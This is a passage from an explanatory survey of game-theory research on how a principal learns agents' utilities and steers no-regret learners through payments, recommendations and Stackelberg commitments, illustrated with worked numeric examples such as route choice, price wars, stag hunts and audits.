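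An agent that adapts quickly can be just as misleading. Suppose it plays A for 1,000 rounds without payments, and then B for 1,000 rounds in which the principal pays 1 for B. It earns 2,000 in total, while always playing A or always playing B would have earned 1,500, so its regret is −500. If the principal now offers 0.6 for B, the agent can play A for 5,000 rounds, losing 0.1 each time, before its regret rises above zero. The no-regret assumption does not constrain what it plays during those rounds.

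### Lowering the payment on whatever the agent plays

Zhang and colleagues' principal adjusts all the payments continually instead of testing them one at a time. It starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent played, then raises all the payments equally so that they still average 1. If the agent randomises, the principal lowers each payment in proportion to the action's probability. Every payment must stay between 0 and 2. At the end, the principal estimates each action's utility as 1 minus the action's average payment over the rounds.

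With m actions and T rounds, the principal lowers the payment by √(m/T), which is 0.2 for two actions and 50 rounds. Lowering A's payment by 0.2 and then raising both payments by 0.1 moves 0.1 from A to B. The table shows the first six rounds for an agent that always picks the action with the higher total of utility and payment.

| Round | Payment for A | Payment for B | Total for A | Total for B | Agent plays |
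|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | A |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.35 | A |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.55 | 1.45 | A |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.45 | 1.55 | B |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.55 | 1.45 | A |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.45 | 1.55 | B |

From round 3 on, the payments alternate around 0.75 and 1.25. Over all 50 rounds they average 0.758 and 1.242, so the estimated utilities are 0.242 and −0.242. The true utilities, measured from their average of 0.5, are 0.25 and −0.25. The principal therefore estimates the gap as 0.484, close to the true 0.5. Strategic equivalence prevents the principal from learning the average.

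The method works because the principal and the agent are in effect playing a zero-sum game, in which the agent tries to raise its total of utility and payment and the principal tries to lower it. The payments must average 1, so the principal cannot stop paying. Its best choice is to pay 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B, which makes both actions worth 1.5 to the agent. Any other payments with the same average would make one action worth more than 1.5, and the agent could choose it. The principal can play this game without knowing the utilities, because it only has to lower the payment for whichever action the agent plays.

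A learner with a long memory may keep playing A well after the payments have passed 0.75 and 1.25, so the payments can keep oscillating, but their averages still approach the right values. Suppose B's average payment were 1.25 + δ. Always playing B would then have earned the agent 1.5 + δ per round, so an agent with little regret must have earned nearly as much. But the principal's rule is also a no-regret algorithm. If the principal had paid 0.75 and 1.25 in every round, the agent would have earned 1.5 per round whatever it did, so under the rule it cannot have earned much more. So δ is at most the sum of the two sides' average regrets, which shrinks over time.

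Under this rule, the agent's regret also can't fall far below zero. The average totals for A and B add up to 3, so always playing the better of the two would have earned at least 1.5 per round, and the agent itself earns little more than 1.5.

For an agent with m actions, the principal needs on the order of

(m³ + C²m²) / ε²

rounds. With ten actions, C = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is about 140,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Halving the error takes four times as many.

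### Holding the other agents still

An agent's utilities depend on what the others do, so the principal studies one agent at a time while holding the others at a chosen action profile. In each round, it privately sends the agent under study a neutral signal and gives it the payments described above. It privately sends every other agent a signal that names an action, and pays that agent 2 units for playing it. Since utilities differ by at most 1, obeying is better by at least 1 whatever anyone else does, so a no-regret learner rarely disobeys. The principal repeats this for every agent and every action profile of the others.

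In the example of the two firms that always cut their prices, the principal can pay one firm to keep its prices high, and it learns that cutting then earns the other firm 2 more (5 instead of 3). If it has the first firm cut instead, it learns that cutting earns the other firm 1 more (1 instead of 0). Dividing the profits by 5 puts them on the scale that the method requires. Because of strategic equivalence, the principal still does not learn that both firms would prefer it if neither cut its prices.

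The payment of 2 would keep the other agents playing the actions the principal wants even without signals. Zhang and colleagues need the signals to keep an agent's past from affecting its own test. By the time the principal reaches the last agent, it has paid that agent to play one action after another while testing the others. If the agent played the actions it was paid for, it has earned far more than any fixed action would have. With that surplus, it could ignore the new payments in its own test for about as long as all the earlier tests had lasted.

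To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent has low regret for each signal separately. The agent then can't use credit from obeying the signal "play A" to offset regret under the neutral signal. An agent can meet this condition by running a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each signal. A program can easily do this, but a firm that recognises that the game is the same under every signal may not. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a principal could learn a group's utilities from payments alone. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which a principal makes recommendations but pays nothing.

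### How many rounds and how much money

For n agents with M action profiles, the number of rounds is at most a polynomial in M and C, divided by ε². Zhang and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least on the order of

nM log(1/ε) / log M and C²/(4ε²)

rounds, whichever is larger. The first amount comes from counting information. The game has about nM unknown numbers, and seeing one action profile out of M can convey only log M bits. The second comes from the agents' imperfect learning. If an agent's average regret can be as large as 2ε, its behaviour need not reflect utility differences of that size.

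The second amount does not apply to agents that reason perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also consider agents that play only rationalizable actions, which are those left after repeatedly deleting every action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other agents do. The principal can then find each utility to accuracy ε by binary search, in about nM log(1/ε) rounds. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the number of rounds, compared with a 10,000-fold increase for no-regret learners.

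M grows quickly with the number of agents. For the earlier game with seven drivers and four routes, even the information bound is about 27,000 rounds at ε = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues' method treats every payoff as a separate unknown. A principal who knew that each route's delay depends only on how many drivers use it could presumably learn the game much faster.

The payments are also large. To study one of the seven drivers, the principal pays each of the other six 2 units per round, twice the full range of their utilities. A single agent that always takes the best action costs the principal little, as in the example where the total payment was about 0.5. With several agents, some of the expense is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that when each agent's payment depends only on its own action, the total payment can be at least on the order of the number of rounds needed to learn a game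 with one fewer agent.

To see why, suppose two firms compete only on days when a landowner opens a market hall, and opening it costs the landowner 1 unit. The principal can learn about the competition only on those days, and it has to pay the landowner for each one.

### Steering the agents afterwards

One reason to learn agents' utilities is to move the agents to a better outcome. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers a principal who already knows the utilities. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters each get 1 if both hunt the stag and 0.6 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 0.7. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares together are both equilibria, so learners may settle on the worse one.

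The principal promises each hunter a small bonus α for hunting the stag, plus 1 unit more if the other hunter goes after hares. Hunting the stag is then worth 1 + α whatever the other hunter does, while hunting hares is worth at most 0.7. Once both hunt the stag, the principal pays each only the bonus. If it sets α at about T^(−1/4), both the average payment and the share of rounds spent away from the target shrink at that rate.

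The total payment still has to grow with time, because Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that agents can exhaust any fixed budget without building up much regret. The agents play the old equilibrium whenever the payments offered are too small to disturb it, and otherwise they take the money. They can take it only a limited number of times before the budget runs out, and after that they return to the old equilibrium permanently.

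Zhang and colleagues propose that a principal who doesn't know the agents' utilities can learn the game first and then steer the agents. Of the T rounds in total, learning takes about T^(2/3) for each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions. If T is a million, that is 10,000 rounds per case. Two agents with two actions each have four cases, so learning takes 40,000 rounds, or 4% of the total. The principal then computes the outcome it likes best and steers the agents there, adding a little to each payment in case its estimates are slightly wrong.

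The principal judges outcomes by its own utility minus what it pays, and sometimes its best option is to keep paying forever. Suppose two players each choose X or Y. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices differ, player 2 gets 1 if they match, and the principal wants above all to avoid both choosing X. It can recommend each of the other three combinations a third of the time. When it recommends Y to player 1 and X to player 2, player 2 would rather switch to Y and match, so the principal pays player 2 one unit to obey. The payments average a third of a unit per round, and with them neither player gains by disobeying.

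Zhang and colleagues prove that the principal's average result comes within order T^(−1/4) of the best outcome of this kind. They also prove that, against some no-regret learners, even a principal who knew the game from the start could do no better in the long run. The factor in front of T^(−1/4) is a polynomial in M only because of the learning stage. A principal who already knew the utilities would need a number of rounds that depends on the number of agents and the number of actions per agent, not on the number of profiles. Nobody yet knows whether a principal can steer well without first learning the whole game.

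### A fresh context for every test

Yorulmaz and Başar return to testing one payment at a time, and make it work by starting each test in a new context. A context is a signal that marks a separate learning problem, so the agent carries no running totals or credit from one test to the next. Zhang and colleagues had considered this but preferred their own method, because ordinary halving adds a factor of log(1/ε).

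A payment very close to the switching point leaves the agent almost indifferent, so its choices reveal little. Yorulmaz and Başar therefore test two payments, one a quarter of the current range below the midpoint and the other a quarter above it. At least one is always far enough from the switching point to give a clear result.

In the example with A worth 0.75 and B worth 0.25, the range for the gap starts as 0 to 1, so the principal tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for B. If C is 1, each test lasts 256 rounds and the agent's regret is at most √256 = 16. Either payment leaves a difference of 0.25 between the two actions, so the agent can play the worse one (B with the payment of 0.25, A with 0.75) in at most 64 rounds. After allowing for regret, the principal concludes that the gap is between 0.17 and 0.83. The next two tests take 576 rounds each and narrow the range to between 0.28 and 0.72.

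Tests get longer as the range narrows, because the payments are closer to the switching point and the agent loses less by choosing wrongly. The last few tests therefore take most of the rounds, and the total for one agent is on the order of mC²/ε², without the extra logarithmic factor. For a group, the principal again pays the other agents 2 units to stay at a chosen profile, and needs on the order of Mn³C²/ε² rounds. This bound is proportional to M, whereas Zhang and colleagues' grows with a higher power of M.

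However, Yorulmaz and Başar's method has to assume more about the agents. Zhang and colleagues' method gives each agent only one more signal than it has actions. Yorulmaz and Başar's needs on the order of n²M log(1/ε) contexts, or about 2.7 million for the seven drivers at ε = 0.1, and the agents must start learning afresh in each one, although the game never changes. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption among the important problems that remain. Until someone does, their method is best suited to a principal who can reset the agents' memories.

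### Games in which the principal sees only the path

Many games have several stages, and the principal sees only the moves that the players make. Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the established firm then decides whether to start a price war. If the first firm stays out, the principal doesn't find out whether the established firm would have started one. Zhang and colleagues' learning method does not cover such games, but Yorulmaz and Başar extend their own method to them.

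The principal can pay the entrant to enter, but the established firm's hidden plans can also mislead it. Suppose the principal wants to know how much the entrant values peaceful entry, so it pays the established firm not to start a price war. As long as the entrant stays out, the established firm never has to act, so it can plan a price war without losing its payment. Because the entrant's regret depends on what would have happened if it had entered, this plan would justify staying out, and the principal would underestimate the value of peaceful entry.

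Yorulmaz and Başar solve this by compensating the agent under study whenever another agent departs from its prescribed action. The extra payment is large enough to leave the studied agent no worse off than if everyone had complied. An unseen plan for a price war then gives the entrant no reason to stay out. The principal can run the same pair of payment tests as before, counting only the rounds in which play reaches the decision under study and everyone has otherwise followed the prescribed plan.

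For every decision, this method estimates how much the agent's expected payoff differs between the available actions, given everyone's plans for the rest of the game. It does not recover the utility of each final outcome, but the payoff differences are enough to check for an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which the principal reveals each recommendation only when an agent reaches the relevant decision and no agent gains by disobeying.

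In the table, J is the number of combinations of a joint plan, an agent, a decision that the plan can reach, and an action there. ρ is the smallest probability that play reaches any of these decisions. The entries for the two methods omit constants, and the entry for several stages also omits logarithms and the dependence on C. The last column gives lower bounds that hold for every method, up to constants.

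| Game | Zhang and colleagues | Yorulmaz and Başar | Largest of these is a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | (m³ + C²m²)/ε² | mC²/ε² | m log(1/ε)/log m; C²/ε² |
| Several agents, one stage | polynomial in M and C, over ε² | Mn³C²/ε² | nM log(1/ε)/log M; C²/ε² |
| Several stages, only the path seen | not covered | Jn²/(ρ²ε²) | J log(1/ε)/log J; C²/ε²; 1/ρ |

Studying a decision that play reaches once in a thousand rounds takes at least about a thousand rounds. But the method's guarantee allows for a million times as many rounds as it would if play always reached the decision, because the bound depends on the square of ρ.

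J can be very large even in small games. In Kuhn poker, two players each hold one of three cards and bet once. Each player has six decisions with two actions each, which gives 64 plans per player, 4,096 joint plans and up to 98,304 combinations. The rarest decisions come up in one deal out of six. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.4 billion rounds, and the constant in the theorem is itself above 5,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and a principal may learn about real agents much faster, but it should not expect to learn a large multi-stage game completely in this way.

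Yorulmaz and Başar's principal starts steering before it has fully learned the game. It sets aside about T^(3/4) of the T rounds for learning, spread over the whole period, and uses the others to steer with its latest estimates. Each time it finishes estimating the game, it halves the permitted error and starts again. The shortfall from the best equilibrium shrinks at the rate T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. Provided the agents treat each context separately, this settles Zhang, Farina and colleagues' open question of whether a principal who sees only the path can find the best equilibrium and steer towards it at the same time.

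The average payment over T rounds shrinks only at the rate T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. The principal must also be able to make very large single payments, up to about 90 units for two agents and a million rounds, although no outcome of the game is worth more than 1 to either agent. Zhang, Farina and colleagues had already proved that no fixed limit on single payments is enough when the principal sees only the path of play. In their example, a group hunts either a stag or hares, and the principal can reward a hunter for switching to the stag only at a point that play seldom reaches. The less often play reaches that point, the larger the reward has to be.

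Yorulmaz and Başar tested the combined procedure on the stag hunt and Kuhn poker, using simulated players that ran a standard learning algorithm. In the stag hunt, the players began to follow recommendations almost at once, and the payments fell soon after. The outcome improved more slowly because the principal's early recommendations were close to random. In Kuhn poker, the payments, the disobedience and the shortfall all declined over 50,000 steering rounds, after a brief unsettled start. The stag hunt is an easy case because the outcome the principal wants is already an equilibrium without payments. The published curves cover only the steering rounds, so they do not show how long the principal took to learn either game.

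## Learning without paying: recommendations and a leader's commitments

Many principals cannot pay the agents they want to understand. A navigation app can only suggest routes, and an inspector can only announce how often it will inspect. But an agent's best choice depends on what it expects others to do, so a principal that can change those expectations can learn from how the agent reacts.

### What a recommendation tells an agent

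In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, the principal, called a moderator, can only recommend actions. Each round, it announces a probability distribution over action profiles, draws one profile from it, and privately tells each agent its recommended action. The agents then choose their actions freely, and the principal observes what they chose.

An agent can also learn something about the others from its own suggestion, because the principal draws all the actions jointly. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, use the same app, which announces that it will pick one of three plans with equal probability: both take the highway, Ann takes the highway and Ben the bridge, or Ann takes the bridge and Ben the highway. If the app suggests the bridge to Ann, she knows that it has sent Ben to the highway. If it suggests the highway to her, Ben is equally likely to be on either road.

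Let x be the announced distribution, and suppose agent i hears action a but takes a′ instead. If it did so because a′ was at least as good, then

Σ x(a, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do. Each deviation is thus a linear inequality on the agent's utilities, much like the inequalities a principal gets from watching an equilibrium. But a principal that only watches has to accept whatever frequencies the agents produce. Here the principal chooses x, so it can choose which comparison the agent has to make.

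### Signs, ratios and a common scale

Suppose Ann's utilities are as follows, and the app does not know them.

| Ann takes | Ben on the highway | Ben on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0 | 8 |
| Side streets | 3 | 6 |
| Bridge | 7 | 0 |

We assume that Ann takes only routes at least as good as the suggested one, given what she expects of Ben. She takes each of these routes with probability proportional to exp(βg), where g is her gain from switching to it and β measures how strongly she favours larger gains. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* calls this quantal response, although the usual version also allows worse actions. The app isn't given β, so it uses only whether Ann ever takes each route, not how often.

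The app first determines the signs of the utility differences. It suggests the highway to both drivers, and over several rounds Ann sometimes takes the side streets and sometimes the bridge. Both routes must therefore be better for her than the highway when Ben is on the highway. When the app sends Ben over the bridge instead, Ann always stays on the highway, so both alternatives are then worse for her.

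The app then learns the ratios between Ann's gains and losses. It keeps suggesting the highway to Ann and announces that it will send Ben there with probability p. At p = 0.5 Ann sometimes takes the side streets but never the bridge, and at p = 0.75 she sometimes takes the bridge. Repeatedly halving the interval between these values shows that the bridge becomes better than the highway at p = 8/15 (about 0.533). At that point a gain of 7 when Ben is on the highway offsets a loss of 8 when he is on the bridge, so the app learns the ratio 7 to 8. The same search with the side streets in place of the bridge ends at 0.4, which gives a ratio of 3 to 2. If the app suggests the side streets and watches for Ann to take the bridge, the search ends at 0.6, which gives 2 to 3.

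The app now knows each comparison except for its scale. With Ben on the highway first and on the bridge second, Ann's gains are:

- side streets instead of the highway: r · (3, −2)
- bridge instead of the side streets: s · (2, −3)
- bridge instead of the highway: t · (7, −8)

The first two lines must add up to the third, so 3r + 2s = 7t and 2r + 3s = 8t. Solving these gives s = 2r and t = r. Setting r to 1 gives the differences in the table. r remains unknown, because finding it would require a payment of known size.

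For n agents with at most m actions each and M action profiles, the procedure needs on the order of

mnM log(1/ε)

announced distributions to learn the utilities to accuracy ε, up to strategic equivalence and each agent's scale. For the earlier game with seven drivers and four routes, that is about 1.1 million distributions at ε = 0.1. The principal also has to use each distribution repeatedly, because an agent may have a better action available and not take it for a while. The paper's bound is m · exp(βC) · ln(1/δ) rounds per distribution, where C is the largest utility difference and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong conclusion. For Ann, with δ = 0.05, this is 9 rounds if β is 0 and about 27,000 if β is 1.

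### Why an agent that always chooses best reveals less

The number of rounds grows with β because an agent with a high β nearly always takes the best route available and rarely the second best. In the limit, the agent never takes the second best, and the app cannot recover Ann's utilities in any number of rounds.

If Ann always takes the best route, her choice depends only on p. She takes the highway when p is below 0.4, the side streets between 0.4 and 0.6, and the bridge above 0.6. The app can find both switching points, but it never observes a switch between the highway and the bridge, because that switch would come at 0.533, where she prefers the side streets to either. Without that third comparison, the app can't put the other two on a common scale.

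Suppose the bridge were worth 5 to Ann with Ben on the highway and 3 with Ben on the bridge, instead of 7 and 0. Her switching points would still be 0.4 and 0.6, so no recommendation could distinguish the two sets of utilities. But they are not strategically equivalent. If the side streets close and Ben takes the highway with probability 0.52, Ann takes the highway under the original utilities and the bridge under the new ones.

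This is the central result of *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*. Apart from exceptional coincidences among the payoffs, the principal can identify any game without weakly dominated actions if agents may take any action that improves on the suggestion. If agents always take the best action, it cannot identify some of these games. (An action is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better.)

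The paper also describes exactly which games the principal can't tell apart when agents choose their best action. Beliefs about the other agents divide into regions according to which action is best, and the principal sees only the borders between neighbouring regions. Ann's three routes, plotted by their two utilities, are the points (0, 8), (3, 6) and (7, 0). The direction of the line from one point to the next determines the belief at which she switches routes. The line's length doesn't affect her choices, so the bridge can move from (7, 0) towards (3, 6), to (5, 3), without changing what the principal sees. With more agents or actions, the points become the corners of a solid, and its faces can move in or out as long as they don't tilt and no corner appears or disappears.

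Best responses sometimes leave less undetermined than this. An agent with only two actions makes only one comparison, so it has no second scale to relate to the first. When the other agents have at least three combinations of actions, three regions can meet at one belief, and the borders around that point fix the relative scales of the three actions.

### What the method takes for granted

The procedure assumes that each agent expects the others to follow their suggestions. But the suggestions it uses for learning are often bad for the agents who receive them. To study Ann, the app may have to suggest the highway to Ben 53% of the time, and he may prefer to be elsewhere. If Ann notices that Ben disobeys, she will stop believing the announced distribution, and the app will attribute her choices to the wrong belief. The principal with money avoids this by paying the other agents to stay where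 it wants them.

The app will also wrongly infer that a worse route was better if Ann takes it by mistake even once. Under ordinary quantal response, every action occurs sooner or later, so the principal would learn nothing from seeing that an action has occurred and would have to compare how often each one does.

Dominated actions are another obstacle. The two firms that always cut their prices each gain 2 from cutting if the rival keeps prices high and 1 if the rival cuts too. Each firm prefers to cut whatever it believes about its rival, so there is no switching point to search for. Without payments, the principal learns that cutting is always better but not the ratio of the two gains, which it could learn by offering payments.

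### When obedience is enough

Many principals care more about agents following their advice than about what the agents want. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* gives these principals a second method and measures its regret, which here means the total amount agents gained by deviating from the advice.

The principal keeps a set of all the utilities that fit the responses so far. It guesses a point near the middle of the set, computes a correlated equilibrium for that guess and recommends actions from it. It keeps the guess as long as everyone obeys. When someone deviates, the true utilities must satisfy the inequality above. The deviation would have gained nothing under the guessed utilities, so the guess either violates the inequality or lies on its boundary. Because the guess is near the middle of the set, the inequality removes a large part of the set, and the principal makes a new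 guess from what remains.

Total regret over T rounds is at most on the order of nM log T. For Ann and Ben, who have six action profiles between them, this bound is about 170 over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. For the seven drivers, it is about 1.6 million over the same number of rounds, or more than 1 per round. Since the method scales utilities to be no larger than about 1, the bound guarantees very little for the drivers until the app has run for far longer.

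The bound holds under both models of behaviour, including the one under which the game cannot be identified, because the principal needs to know only which recommendations the agents will obey. Games with the same best-response regions have the same correlated equilibria. A principal can even succeed while learning almost nothing. For example, if it tells both firms to cut their prices, they obey every time, and it never finds out how much either would lose by disobeying.

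### Committing first and watching the reply

A principal that takes part in the game can also change what an agent expects by committing to a strategy. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, publicly commits to a mixed strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and replies. Here the principal is the leader, and each query consists of a commitment and the follower's reply.

In the earlier audit example, let the principal be the auditor. The manager gains 2 by preparing the books if there is an audit and 3 by leaving them sloppy if there is not, so it prepares them when the announced audit rate is at least 0.6. The principal can find this rate by binary search but, as with passive observation, learns only the ratio of the two gains. If it wants prepared books with as few audits as possible, it should commit to a rate of 0.6. The manager is indifferent at that rate, and the theory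 usually assumes that an indifferent follower picks the reply the principal prefers. A cautious principal would audit slightly more often in case the manager does not.

In general, the follower's replies divide the possible commitments into regions, one for each reply. If the principal knows the regions, it can solve a small linear program for each and pick the best result, which always lies at a corner of some region. These regions are the same kind as Ann's, so they leave the same ambiguity about the follower's utilities. But this ambiguity doesn't make the principal worse off, since its best commitment depends only on where the borders are.

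Most of this research considers a single follower. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* notes that a recent extension to several followers assumes they do not affect one another, which leaves out much of what makes a group hard to study.

### How queries find the borders

*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) describes the two methods it builds on. Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala proposed one of them in 2009. It starts from two commitments that get different replies and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a border. A principal with m actions needs m − 1 suitable points to determine a whole border, so the method repeats the search along short lines around the first point. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with m and with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs.

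Binghui Peng and colleagues improved on this in 2019. For each reply, their method keeps an outer estimate of its region, containing every commitment that the known borders have not excluded. It then queries the corners of the estimate. If a corner gets a different reply, a border is still missing. If all the corners get the expected reply, the estimate is correct, because regions are convex, so everything between the corners gets that reply too.

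Halving can find a border exactly if the payoffs have limited precision. Suppose the follower's payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the principal has two actions. Every border is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 20, and two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/380 apart. After nine halvings, the remaining interval is 1/512 wide, so it contains just one candidate.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the 2019 method needs strong assumptions and can fail even when they hold. It assumes that the follower breaks ties in whatever way the method needs, that no region is extremely small, and that borders never coincide or meet in unusual ways. In one example that meets these assumptions, the search ends at the edge of the set of possible commitments, where the method cannot continue. The method also chooses commitments at random with unlimited precision, which means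 two borders can cross the search line so close to its end that telling them apart takes exponentially many halvings.

Their own method removes these assumptions. It queries a point just inside each corner, where ties do not matter, and draws random commitments from a finite grid. A finer grid makes it less likely that the method gets stuck, but it also makes each search longer. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the method finds an optimal commitment after at most about

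n² · [m⁷ · L · log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m)]

queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of the follower's actions, L is the number of bits per payoff, and C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n.

### Why tiny regions are expensive

The term C(m + n, m) is an upper limit on the number of corners a region can have. The limit is 1,771 if the principal has 3 actions and the follower has 20, 184,756 if both have 10, and about 138 billion if both have 20.

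The number of corners matters because a tiny region could lie at any of them. Suppose one of the follower's actions is best only for commitments very close to one corner where other regions meet. A query anywhere else gets the same reply as if that action did not exist, so the principal doesn't learn where to look next. Yet the principal's best commitment may lie in that tiny region. Peng and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this exponential growth when both players have many actions. The number of queries stays polynomial only if m or n is fixed.

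A principal who can accept missing a very small region can do much better, and many later results assume that no such regions exist. These results also assume that the follower replies sincerely, but a follower who sees how its replies affect the principal's commitment can profit by faking its payoffs. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the follower can use polynomially many queries of its own to learn which payoffs to fake.

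### Learning from a follower's mistakes

Wu and colleagues show how much easier the principal's task becomes when the follower is imperfectly rational. Under logit quantal response with noise μ, if the principal commits to its action i, the follower's probabilities for any two replies j and k satisfy

log(probability of j / probability of k) = (vᵢⱼ − vᵢₖ) / μ,

where vᵢⱼ is the follower's utility from reply j. If the principal could see the follower's exact probabilities, this one query would give every difference in row i of the follower's payoff table. One query for each of the principal's m actions therefore reveals the whole table up to strategic equivalence, no matter how many actions the follower has.

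In the manager example with μ = 1, if the auditor always audits, the manager prepares the books 88% of the time, and log(0.88/0.12) is about 2. If the auditor never audits, the manager leaves them sloppy 95% of the time, and log(0.95/0.05) is about 3. Two queries give both gains, while a perfectly rational manager would have revealed only their ratio, and after a longer search. But the principal must know μ to fix the scale. Wu and colleagues take it from experiments with people, where 1/μ is between about 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1.

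Imperfect choices help here for the same reason as in Ann's case: they reveal comparisons that would otherwise stay hidden. Some of those comparisons matter a great deal to the principal. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the follower has a bad reply and a good one, worth 0.9 and 1 to it whatever the principal does. The principal's payoffs are:

| | Follower's bad reply | Follower's good reply |
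|---|---|---|
| First action | 100 | 0.9 |
| Second action | −99 | 1.1 |

Against a perfectly rational follower, the principal should choose the second action and earn 1.1. But if 1/μ is 8, the follower gives the bad reply 31% of the time. The second action then loses the principal about 30 on average, while the first earns it about 32. The principal could not have learned how close the two replies were in value by querying a perfectly rational follower.

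In practice the principal sees single replies, not probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that it then needs on the order of

m · log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

replies to learn the utilities with an average error of εμ, where ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower uses any reply. With ten actions on each side, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, that is about 150,000 replies. If ρ is 0.001, it is 7.6 million.

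A follower can therefore be too rational or too erratic to learn from efficiently. The table shows how many replies the principal needs to measure the difference between two actions with a standard error of 10%, assuming it knows μ.

| Follower takes the better action | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| 52.5% of the time | 40,000 |
| 92% of the time | 230 |
| 99.97% of the time | 4,700 |

A follower that errs about one time in twelve is close to ideal for inferring its goals. If it chooses almost at random, random noise obscures its preferences, and if it almost never errs, the principal has to wait a long time for a mistake.

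Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated games, most of them with ten actions per player. The method queries only the principal's ten unmixed actions. It recovered the payoffs much more accurately than spreading the same number of queries over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 different commitments, so a principal should repeat a few queries many times. When the follower almost always gave the same reply to one of these actions, replacing that action with an even mixture of itself and a random strategy helped, though less so as the follower became more rational. In the main tests, the simulated followers obeyed the logit rule exactly and the method was given the value of μ, conditions a principal can't expect with real people.

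### Followers that learn from experience

So far the follower has replied to each new commitment at once, but a follower that learns from experience may take a long time to change its behaviour. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) have the leader repeat each commitment until it makes up most of the history the follower still takes into account. They assume that every reply region is either empty or reasonably large.

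How long this takes depends on the follower's memory. Suppose the manager responds to the average audit rate over all past rounds. After 1,000 rounds without audits, the principal has to audit 1,500 times in a row to raise the average to 0.6. Lowering the average to 0.3 then takes another 2,500 rounds without audits. If each query doubles the length of the history, 30 queries take about a billion rounds.

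Brown and colleagues prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. In some games, the principal needs exponentially many rounds to find a nearly optimal commitment against a particular mean-based learner, an agent that rarely takes an action whose total payoff so far is far below the best action's. In the same games, a polynomial number of rounds is enough against any agent without swap regret. Such an agent could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another, so it cannot keep using an action long after it stops being the best. Learning is also fast if the agent has low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game.

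The follower does not have to see the commitment. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a follower that forecasts the principal's strategy and best-responds to its forecast. The forecasts need only be calibrated, which means that on days when the follower predicts an audit rate of 60%, for example, the actual rate must average about 60%. The principal can then learn to do as well in the long run as if it had known the follower's payoffs from the start and committed to its best strategy, but no better.

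With a mean-based follower, the principal can save time by making small changes. Raising the average audit rate from 0.50 to 0.51 lengthens the history by only 2%. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) uses such steps to look for a commitment that no small change would improve much. At each point the method finds the neighbouring reply regions and moves into a better one if it can. The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and the paper proves that the exponential part is unavoidable. The resulting commitment may be far from the best one overall, although in security games, where a defender decides which targets to guard, it is as good as the best. The principal also learns only about the regions it passes through, so it may find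 a good commitment and still know little about the follower's goal.

### When no strategy of the principal is enough

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that the no-regret assumption alone is too weak to guarantee that the principal can learn to do about as well as its best commitment. Even if the principal knows that the follower has one of two possible sets of payoffs, every method it could use fails against some no-regret follower. In one of the two games, the principal's total payoff falls short of what its best commitment would earn by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

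The audit example shows how this can happen. Suppose one type of manager prepares the books when the audit rate is at least 30%, and the other only when it is at least 60%. The principal wants prepared books, but audits are costly. If it faces the 60% type, it should settle on 60% and test lower rates in only a vanishing share of rounds. A manager of the 30% type can therefore imitate the 60% type by keeping sloppy books in those few rounds and preparing them at 60%, as it would anyway, and lose very little in total. The principal can't tell the two types apart, so it never stops auditing twice as often as it needs to.

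A manager with low adaptive regret could not keep pretending, because it would lose too much over a long enough run of tests at 45%. The exponential method of Brown and colleagues also works against followers without low adaptive regret. But it assumes a limit on the follower's regret after any number of rounds, which lets the principal make each test long enough to get a true answer.

Results like these are easy to misread because they differ in several ways at once. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) advises keeping track of what the principal knows, which learning rule the follower uses, and which benchmark the principal's payoff is compared with. The benchmark matters because the best fixed commitment doesn't always earn the principal the most. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that a principal can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner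 by changing its strategy over time, but not against a no-swap-regret follower.

### Followers of unknown types

A principal may also face a different follower in every round, as a border inspector does. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each follower's type is a random draw from a fixed distribution. The principal doesn't know the distribution or any type's payoffs.

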